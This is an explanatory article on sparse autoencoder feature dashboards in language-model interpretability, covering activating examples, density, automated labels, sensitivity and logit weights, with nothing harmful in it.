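# SAE feature dashboards: per-latent summaries for inspecting sparse autoencoders

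## What a feature dashboard shows and where the format came from

A feature dashboard is a one-page summary of a single latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train to make a language model's internal state readable. It rewrites that state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one latent, which many papers call a "feature", hence the dashboard's name. Only a few latents are on for any given word. To help a person guess what one latent responds to, the dashboard shows the texts that switch it on, how often and how strongly it comes on, and which next words it makes more or less likely.

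One such page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, opens with two automated labels, which are short descriptions written by a language model. The first begins "terms related to technology and tools", and the second mentions visual content and data representation.

The dashboard next shows two lists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The first list holds the tokens whose logits the latent lowers most, including "asus", "BUG" and "Tycoon", all at about −0.4. The second holds the tokens whose logits it raises most, including "hips" at 1.16, "mith" at 1.12, and then "paces", "poons", "pring" and "uggest". Adding an "s" to the front of each of these fragments makes a word, such as "smith" or "suggest".

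One line gives the density, the share of tokens in a dataset on which the latent is active. Here it is 0.981%, or about one token in a hundred.

The rest of the page consists of activating examples, which are snippets of text, each with one token singled out and the latent's activation on that token shown beside it. The list runs from "tests" (7.61), "hooks" and "drawings" at the top, through "reservoirs" and "desserts", down to "planes" (0.93). All but one of the 57 tokens are plural nouns, but neither label mentions plurals, so a reader who looked only at the labels would get the wrong idea of the latent.

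The panels often agree. For example, one Neuronpedia latent from GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, is labeled "words related to dashboards", and its top tokens include "boards", "board" and "cam", which complete "dashboards", "dashboard" and "dashcam". Its density is 0.013%, so it would be active on roughly 400 of the page's about 3.1 million tokens (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each). Graphical versions usually add a histogram of activations. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's guide to its pages, also describes a list of correlated neurons and a box where readers can try the latent on their own text.

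### Why latents need inspection

Before SAEs, the neuron was the obvious thing to inspect. Current language models, called transformers, contain multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and a neuron is one of the numbers that such a layer computes for each token. Neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. When it is active, the input could be any of these four unrelated kinds of text, and probably others.

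The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents each one with a different combination of neurons. Each neuron is then part of many combinations. This works because most of the things are absent from most texts, so their combinations rarely interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition so that its neurons could be read directly, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They explain why with a toy case in which four equally likely contexts, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in context A and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both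 A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss.

An SAE leaves the model as it is and looks for the combinations afterwards. Let x be the vector of neuron activations on one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

where d_i is the direction of latent i (its decoder direction, a vector of length one), f_i(x) is the latent's activation on that token, and b is a fixed offset. The activations come from the formula

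f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

Here W_e is a learned matrix, b_e is a learned offset, and b_d is the same offset as b in the first equation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be entirely off. Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. It is needed because a vector of 512 numbers cannot determine 4,096 unknown activations unless nearly all of them are zero.

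Anthropic's later SAEs, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), no longer subtract b_d, and their decoder directions can vary in length. The paper defines a latent's activation as f_i(x) multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, so activations on dashboards have comparable meanings for both kinds of SAE.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately and sparsely, without reference to words or concepts. The result is a numbered list of unlabeled directions, in which latent 3450 might respond to Arabic script and latent 3451 to something unrelated, so someone has to inspect each latent to learn what it responds to. Training also doesn't use the directions' effects on the model's output, so comparing the tokens a latent promotes with the examples that activate it is a real check on an interpretation.

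### The 2023 interface

People were reading the texts that most activate a unit well before SAEs became popular. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues built a neuron viewer on top of a pipeline that collected top-activating texts (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*), and OpenAI released machine-written explanations for every neuron in GPT-2.

Most of the panels for SAE latents also predate Anthropic's paper. A post dated 17 July 2023 links to an earlier forum post, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, which describes an SAE trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For individual latents, the forum post showed examples sampled evenly across the range of activations, and the tokens that score highest when the latent's decoder direction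 is multiplied by the model's output matrix. It also showed "ablated text", made by removing the tokens of a passage one at a time and colouring each by how much its removal lowered the latent's activation. A comment below the post explains how each panel was made. The author also deleted directions from the model to see which predictions got worse, a test already used in an earlier post in the series, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*.

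These were hand-picked illustrations in a quick write-up. On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published an interface covering every latent of 90 SAEs, or "dictionaries", trained on two deliberately small transformers. Each transformer had one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and the two differed only in their random seed. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their paper concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents, called A/1. An identifier such as A/1/3450 gives the model, the dictionary and the latent.

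Brian Chen built the interface, with support from Shan Carter. Readers can search the latents or sort them by maximum activation, by density or at random. The interface lists the tokens each latent promotes and suppresses, and groups activating examples from the strongest activations to the weakest. Each example shows a selected token with four tokens on either side, taken from a sample of 100 million tokens of the training data. An orange background marks the tokens on which the latent is active. Underlines show the result of an ablation, in which the researchers set the latent to zero and ran the model again. A blue underline means the model then predicted the token less well, and a red underline means it predicted the token better.

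A second, per-text interface shows 25 passages and lists every latent active on each token. This view is better when several latents each cover part of a subject. For example, the main latent for Arabic script is inactive on some occurrences of the prefix "al-", and the per-text view shows another Arabic latent active on exactly those occurrences.

Later tools followed the per-latent page format. The *sae-vis announcement post* describes Callum McDougall's open-source library as a way to make dashboards like Anthropic's. Neuronpedia now lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

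Anthropic put so much work into a viewer because it had no good metric to use instead. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to judge an SAE by how compactly it encodes the data, but that measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They wrote that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

So they measured human judgment by having Adam Jermyn, a co-author, score 412 groups of examples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric amounts to instructions for reading a dashboard. The rater forms an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples at every strength, then awards up to 14 points for confidence in the interpretation, how well the active tokens and the promoted tokens each fit it, and how specific it is. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.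 The exact figures are uncertain because the only rater came from the team that built the SAEs, but the gap is very large and the blinding guards against the most obvious bias. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues still had no gold-standard measure of quality for their SAEs, which had up to 34 million latents and were trained on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What a label claims

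Calling A/1/3450 an Arabic-script latent implies two separate claims. The first, specificity, is that Arabic script is usually present when the latent is active. The second, sensitivity, is that the latent is usually active when Arabic script is present. (In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of negatives that a test gets right.) *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) combines the two by asking whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that its explanation picks out.

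Bricken and colleagues put more effort into specificity, because a lack of it makes a neuron polysemantic. Specificity is also easier to check than sensitivity. Anyone can collect the texts on which a latent fires and judge whether they fit the label, and Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus do this for about 1,000 activations of each latent they studied closely. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, including those on which the latent is off, and Templeton and colleagues reported that they had no rigorous way to produce one at scale. Activating examples can't be used to measure sensitivity either, because they exclude by definition any passage where the latent should have fired but didn't.

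### Automated labels and their scores

Nobody can read millions of dashboards, so language models now write most labels. The method is based on the work of Bills and colleagues. A language model reads examples of text with the latent's activations and writes a short explanation of the latent. In a fresh session, a model receives only that explanation and some new text, and predicts the activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Researchers call this simulation scoring.

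In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude 2 wrote each label from the latent's top and bottom logits and 49 examples: ten from the top band of activation, two from each of twelve other bands, five random ones, and ten in which the tokens that activate the latent most strongly appeared in other contexts. It then predicted activations on 60 different examples of nine tokens each, 540 predictions in all. The spread across bands matters because, with only the strongest examples and random text, the test for a rarely active latent reduces to telling its largest activations from zero, and a label can pass even if it is wrong about everything in between.

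A high automated score shows that a latent is easy to describe and predict, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. As a control, Anthropic shuffled the weights of its transformer, trained an SAE on the result, and found that the median automated score went up. Many of the latents from the shuffled model fired on one particular token wherever it occurred, which made them easy to label. The human rubric favoured the latents from the real model, partly because it gave points for sensible logit effects and the shuffled model had none.

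Simulation also tends to give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that released an open-source labelling pipeline in July 2024, illustrates this with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every activating text, but low precision because it also covers many texts on which the latent is off. A simulator given this label could mark every "stop" and still correlate well with the latent's real activations. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". A label's recall is the same measure as the latent's specificity, and its precision is the same as the latent's sensitivity.

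EleutherAI tested two scoring methods that are cheaper than simulation. In detection, a model reads whole passages and uses the label to pick out those that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage activates the latent, but some have the wrong tokens highlighted, and the model must pick out the passages with correct highlighting. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. At the prices of the time, scoring a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $2,500 by detection or fuzzing and $96,000 by simulation. Neither method reliably catches labels that are too broad, because randomly chosen passages rarely include text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent.

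The scores also use different scales. Simulation scores are correlations, so a useless label scores zero, while detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies, so guessing scores one half. Neuronpedia shows scores of up to 100 beside some of its labels, and users can click to see how the scoring went. It acknowledges that automated labelling fails on "many" occasions. Its newer labelling method gives the language model a latent's top logits as well as its top activations.

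## Activating examples and histograms: how they are made and what they miss

Automated labels and human guesses both start from activating examples, so how the software picks those examples limits how accurate either can be. The software runs a sample of text through the language model, feeds the model's internal vector at each token into the SAE, and records every latent's activation. For each latent, it keeps the tokens with the highest activations and usually draws some more from lower in the range. The histogram includes only nonzero activations, sorted into bins, because a bar for the zeros would dwarf the rest. The density is the fraction of sampled tokens on which the latent activates.

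The resulting counts can be small. Neuronpedia's page for one latent from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each (3,145,728 tokens) and a density of 0.004%. That gives about 126 active tokens, or roughly 110 to 142 allowing for rounding in the displayed density. Active tokens also tend to clump, since a prompt with one Arabic word usually has many, so the 126 tokens could come from a handful of documents. Bricken and colleagues limited this clumping by taking only ten tokens from each context in their sample of 100 million.

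A latent that is active on one token in a million would have about three examples in the Llama sample. In the dictionary A/1, 292 of the 4,096 latents were active on less than a millionth of the sample, and another 168 were never active. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their later analyses. When they plotted the densities of a dictionary's latents, they often saw two clusters, for example one near 10⁻⁵ and one near 10⁻⁷. Almost all latents in the higher-density cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the lower-density cluster were. The researchers suspect that the lower-density cluster is an artifact of SAE training. In a replication outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda found that more than half of the latents in one SAE had very low densities, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. A very low density is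 a reason to suspect an artifact, although some real concepts are rare.

Sample sizes also differ between SAEs. Neuronpedia's page for an Arabic latent in the small open model Gemma 2 2B lists 36,864 prompts, 50% more than the Llama page. A larger sample tends to contain a higher maximum activation, which changes the scale of the histogram.

Prompt length matters more. For an Arabic latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the SAE, but the dashboard's prompts are 128 tokens long. A latent that fires when a text returns to a name from 500 tokens earlier could not respond to that pattern in these prompts. Its dashboard would be empty or, worse, would show only other text that happens to activate it.

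### The Arabic-script latent from weak to strong

Arabic script makes a good test case because a computer can recognise it without looking at the latent. For A/1/3450, Bricken and colleagues scored each token with

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

where s is the string of text ending at that token. The score is high when the string is much likelier in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. They estimated it mainly from Unicode, the standard that assigns each script its own blocks of characters, and then coloured the latent's histogram by the score.

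Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, a share more than 600 times as large. The share of active tokens that are Arabic rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The 81% probably understates the latent's specificity, because the test counts punctuation as non-Arabic even within Arabic sentences. It also weights weak and strong activations equally, although strong ones have larger effects on the model's predictions. To correct for the equal weighting, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each part of the histogram by its activation, so that one token at 6 counts as much as twelve tokens at 0.5. Most of the weighted total comes from Arabic text.

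Sensitivity is harder to get from a dashboard. The rules of probability relate it to specificity:

sensitivity = specificity × density ÷ frequency of the concept

If the latent's specificity is 81% and Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, a density of 0.08% would mean that the latent is active on half of all Arabic tokens. The density can't exceed 0.16%, because sensitivity can't exceed one. A dashboard gives the density, and a reader can estimate specificity from the examples, but the dashboard doesn't show how common the concept is. For Arabic, a reader can get this frequency using a Unicode table, but most concepts have no comparable source.

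Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the script test. This correlation reflects both specificity and sensitivity, and it is below 1 partly because other latents cover some of the Arabic text, including the occurrences of "al-" that this one misses. The tokenizer also often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and another latent, A/1/3399, fires on the first while A/1/3450 fires on the last.

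The correlation also depends on the quality of the test. A latent for DNA sequences reached 0.8 and one for Hebrew 0.55. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, reached only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. They chose these latents because the concepts are easy to test for, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for a concept like text about fantasy games.

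### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many dashboards put the strongest examples first, and for A/1/3450 those are nearly all Arabic. A reader who read only these would label the latent correctly but overestimate how specific it is to Arabic. The error can be much worse for a polysemantic neuron, because the top examples may all come from just one of the several subjects it responds to.

Two years before Anthropic's dashboards, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels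 included one about a character taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Any one of these lists would have suggested a simple label for the neuron.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions in BERT's internal space. A shared theme among the top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a particular meaning. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

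Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space, where each dataset occupies its own region and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The ten sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore often close together and look alike, and a different dataset supplies a different group. Annotator error may also contribute. The study's percentages don't carry over to dashboards, because it covered neurons and random directions rather than SAE latents and used one vector per sentence rather than per token. Its advice to check several datasets still applies. A typical dashboard draws on only one, such as SlimPajama for the Llama latent or a part of the Pile for the Gemma latents. The breadth of these collections should help, but they still contain little of some kinds of text.

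To show more than a latent's top examples, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic divided the range from zero to the latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. If the maximum is 11, the first interval covers activations from 0 to 1, the next from 1 to 2, and so on. The resulting examples don't reflect how often each activation strength occurs, because an interval with ten tokens gets as much space as one with ten thousand. The histogram shows those frequencies. Sampling by interval also doesn't correct for a narrow dataset, because the examples in all 11 intervals come from the same text.

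Jermyn rated these intervals blind, judging each one against an interpretation of the whole latent or neuron. The 412 ratings cover 162 latents and neurons, or about two and a half intervals each, so they are better evidence about latents in general than about the full range of any one of them. Because Jermyn was the only annotator, the ratings also can't show how often two readers would agree. In the BERT study, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 8% of the sets from neurons and 38% of the random sets, so disagreement may be most common in sets with the weakest patterns.

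### What weak activations mean

Jermyn's ratings were less consistent in the lower intervals, which matches the fall from 98% to 25% for Arabic. This pattern has several possible explanations, with different consequences for a reader.

When a latent's activations don't match a test or a reader's judgment, the test or reader may be wrong. Bricken and colleagues checked a grid of random examples for the DNA latent, and in all but two of the mismatches with the test, the latent did indicate DNA. The test had missed "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space.

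Alternatively, a weak activation may indicate weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues observe that activation strength seems to track "intensity" or "confidence". Even at the weakest activations of A/1/3450, Arabic is about 190 times as common as in the training data, so a low value could be a reasonable hint that Arabic is likely, in which case the other 75% of tokens are not mistakes.

Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a latent may lie at a slight angle to the direction it should have. If its direction overlaps by a tenth with some unrelated direction, an unrelated signal of size 10 contributes about 1 to the activation, while a real signal of size 10 contributes nearly 10. Unrelated text would then show up only at the bottom of the histogram. A latent from Anthropic's second transformer provides some support for this. It is the closest match there to A/1/3450, with a correlation of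 0.91, but it is more specific between 0 and 1, so at least some of the clutter in that range isn't essential to representing Arabic script.

Weak activations may also carry real information about something other than the latent's main concept. Training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction, so it can use small values of one latent to correct errors elsewhere. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested this idea by training SAEs whose activations can only be zero or one, which eliminates weak activations. The latents became significantly more interpretable, but reconstruction got worse, and more latents were both uninterpretable and active extremely often. After an adjustment for frequency, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better on interpretability than binary ones. Removing weak activations seems to have shifted much of the uninterpretable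 activity elsewhere, and Quirke and colleagues suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate.

None of this evidence shows how much each explanation contributes, and the contributions probably differ between latents. For now, it is safest to treat a label as a description of a latent's strong activations.

### Texts that should activate the latent but don't

Sampling the whole activation range still can't reveal low sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without first writing a label. They collected 15 activating examples per latent, the ten strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. They cut each down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.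 They left out the label because adding an automated one in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The labels were apparently often too general.

The method was limited to latents that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of those examples after shortening. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled met both criteria. The sample came from an SAE with about a million latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for the Gemma 2 models. The filter favours common latents that need little context, so the results leave out many of the latents for which a dashboard's short prompts and small samples are most worrying.

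Most of the remaining latents scored well. Among 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The 82 are 6% of the group, though Tian and colleagues describe them as "many". Sensitivity is also measured coarsely, with only ten texts per latent. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, which could account for some of the 82. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are hard to explain by chance. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated score, so a latent with a good automated score can still have low sensitivity.

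To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, annotators compared texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. At least one annotator was a co-author and the samples were small, but bad imitations clearly weren't the main problem.

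Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested with smaller dictionaries.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one is on. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model's vector for a text about algebra is m + a, where m stands for mathematics in general, a for algebra in particular, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. With one latent for each, both activations are 1, and the penalty is proportional to 2. If the algebra latent's direction instead points along m + a, that latent can reconstruct the whole vector alone with an activation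 of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours keeping the mathematics latent off whenever the text is about algebra.

The mathematics latent's dashboard would then show geometry, calculus and statistics. These all fit the label "mathematics", so a reader would have no reason to notice that algebra was missing. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, which may partly explain why sensitivity falls with width.

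Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a different cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k latents with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero. A latent can switch off because other latents' scores rise, even if its own score barely changes. In one case, a paraphrase that preserved a sentence's content moved a latent from 128th, the last rank kept, to 155th, so it was set to zero.

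To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising k alone from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while raising only the number of latents from 3,072 to 12,288 hardly changed it. Latents closest to the cutoff stopped activating 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

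These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose when more latents were active at once, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over each text before applying the SAE, whereas a dashboard applies the SAE to each token. They also counted a latent as rare if its activation frequency was between 0.5% and 5%, which is at least 125 times the density of the Llama latent with 126 active tokens. A latent that responds to a particular word can also rightly stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. It is still unclear how k affects the latents that fill most dashboards.

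Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to keep a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On texts they hadn't used to design the method, the training raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with little change in reconstruction error. It helped slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

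## Logit effects and ablations: whether the model uses the latent

Activating examples don't show whether the model uses a latent. An SAE learns from the model's internal vectors, which reflect both patterns in the text and what the model does with those patterns. A latent could track Arabic script because Arabic text produces unusual vectors, even if the rest of the model doesn't use that direction. The dashboard's token lists, logit histogram and ablation underlines are about what happens after the latent fires.

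### From a direction to a list of tokens

In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the path from a latent to the output is short enough to write down. When latent i has activation f_i, it contributes f_i d_i to the vector of 512 neuron activations. A matrix, W_down, carries that vector into the residual stream. The model then applies layer norm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each coordinate. Finally, the unembedding matrix, W_unembed, turns the result into one logit per token. Bricken and colleagues multiply these steps together to get the latent's logit weights:

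w_i = d_i W_down π L W_unembed

Here π subtracts the mean, and L is a diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling, because the exact standard deviation depends on everything else in the residual stream. With L held fixed, every step is linear, so the latent adds about f_i × w_i(t) to the logit of token t.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logit weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shift each latent's weights so that their median is zero. A weight of 0.5 then means each unit of activation raises a token's logit by 0.5 relative to the median token. At an activation of 4, the increase is 2, which multiplies the token's odds relative to the median token by e², or about 7.4.

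For an SAE trained on the residual stream, the decoder direction is already in the right space and W_down drops out:

w_i = d_i W_unembed

Some versions apply the final layer norm to d_i first, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). Researchers call this calculation the logit lens because it treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one. It needs one matrix multiplication and no text, so it takes little compute even for millions of latents.

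The dashboard lists the tokens with the highest and lowest weights and plots all the weights in a histogram. A typical histogram has a large mode around zero and a few tokens far to the right. Some latents in GPT-2 Small instead have two broad modes, one for tokens that begin with a space and one for tokens that don't, so a list of ten tokens describes these latents poorly.

### The output side of the Arabic latent

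The histogram for A/1/3450 has the typical shape. Its small right-hand mode consists of Arabic characters and byte tokens used to write them, especially \xd8 and \xd9, which often form the first half of an Arabic character. This fits the latent's activations because it usually fires on the second half of a split character, and the next token in Arabic text is then often the first half of another. By contrast, the neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and many of its top tokens are Russian or Korean.

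Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a latent's effect. The weights could be so small that, even after multiplication by the activation, they hardly change the output. The latent could fire only where other latents make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. Finally, the linear approximation of layer norm could be inaccurate.

Ablation avoids all three problems because it runs the real model on real text. The researchers ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, removed the latent's contribution f_i d_i at every token, and ran the rest of the model. They then compared the probability of each actual next token with and without the latent. Only the output step follows the MLP layer in this transformer, so removing the latent at one token can change only the prediction of the next token.

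In one short passage where A/1/3450 was active on every token, ablating it made the predictions of all the Arabic tokens worse and the prediction of a full stop better. Examples with about half the activation showed the same pattern with smaller effects. The only tokens the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

Bricken and colleagues also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and let it continue with A/1/3450 pinned at its highest observed activation. The generated text matched the Arabic interpretation. Pinning is weaker evidence about normal behaviour than ablation, since the latent would never be that active in a list of numbers, but it shows that the direction can cause Arabic output by itself.

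These tests cover only a few hand-picked latents. For a broader check, the researchers gave a language model each latent's automated label and asked whether the latent should promote various tokens. Half the tokens came from the top of the latent's logit weights and half were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. The 74% overstates how well the activating examples alone predict a latent's output, because the model that wrote the labels had seen some of the top logits, although not the ones in the test. The comparison with neurons is more informative, with accuracy 24 points above guessing for latents and 8 points above for neurons.

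### Interference weights

The large mode around zero also needs explaining, because few of its weights are exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues plotted A/1/3450's logit weights against those of its closest match in their second transformer. The Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, but the weights of the other tokens showed little correlation. That is odd if those weights do something useful, since both models learned from the same data. The researchers suspected "weight interference", a side effect of superposition in which a latent's direction overlaps slightly with those of many unrelated tokens.

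Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this pattern in a network small enough to check. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The effective weight between features i and j is entry (i, j) of WᵀW, the dot product of their two directions. A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so many features must affect each other, although ideally each would affect only itself. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. They describe the work as very preliminary, and they stopped training early because the result then looked more like Anthropic's real histograms. Interference could therefore produce the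 pattern, but the toy model is weak evidence that it does so in real models.

Ignoring small weights doesn't reliably filter out interference. For the base64 latent, useful weights and apparent interference weights overlap in size, partly because many base64 tokens also have ordinary uses. The token "fr", for example, is also an abbreviation for French, so even a useful weight on it may be small.

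Large weights can also be interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study from Anthropic, measured this interference in a trained one-layer transformer. It used a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The researchers estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions. For many weights, they also measured whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse.

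One latent responded mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights were for Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on the East Asian full stop and on bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improved predictions. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

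The French latent is an example of the second problem on Bricken and colleagues' list. Its weights towards Arabic tokens are large, but Arabic almost never follows a French word ending, and other parts of the model already make it very unlikely. A dashboard that sorts tokens by weight would still put the Arabic tokens first. Checking whether the listed tokens could plausibly follow the activating examples can help identify such cases. For the Neuronpedia latent that fires on plural nouns, "mith" and "paces" are unlikely to come straight after "tests" or "hooks", so those weights probably have little effect on the model's ordinary predictions.

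### Why the token lists say less in deep models

A latent affects the output both directly and through later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, adding a layer 8 latent's direction to the residual stream changes what the 17 later layers add to it. The latent's total effect is its direct effect plus the effects of these changes, but the logit weights include only the direct effect.

Arad and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified and measured how far the best-placed token on the list rose in the model's predictions.

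In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both were low. For example, the top tokens of a latent at layer 8 are all versions of "primary", and so are the tokens that activate it. At high strength, amplifying it makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying it doesn't make the model write "primary" itself. The top tokens of a latent at layer 22 are versions of "hair". The latent doesn't fire on them, but amplifying it makes the model write about hair.

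In an early layer, a match between a latent's token list and its activating examples may only show that the latent's direction still resembles the current token's embedding, not that the model uses the latent. This is especially likely in Gemma 2 and GPT-2, which use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits.

A mismatch between the text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the output can be just as misleading, because the two often differ for good reasons. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on months. Adding its direction to the model made the model write the digits of years. The latent turned out to fire only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a natural continuation.

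*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on activating examples with labels based on logit weights. In a sample of 100 Gemma 2 latents whose two labels had both passed the study's tests, the labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was a broader version of the other, or the two described complementary parts of the latent's role. For example, one latent fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

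Labels from activating examples better described what activates a latent, while labels from logit weights better described its effect on the output. To test how well labels describe output effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a latent and asked a language model to pick the resulting text from three sets, using only the label. For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2, the model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from activating examples and 57% with labels from logit weights, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels from logit weights did worse in early layers, consistent with Arad and colleagues' results. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best.

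Logit weights can help with a latent whose dashboard has no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active, using prompts built from the tokens that the latents promoted or suppressed, along with sentences based on their output labels. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from residual-stream SAEs, but only 9% of those from SAEs on MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so they show that a latent can fire, but not when it would fire in ordinary text.

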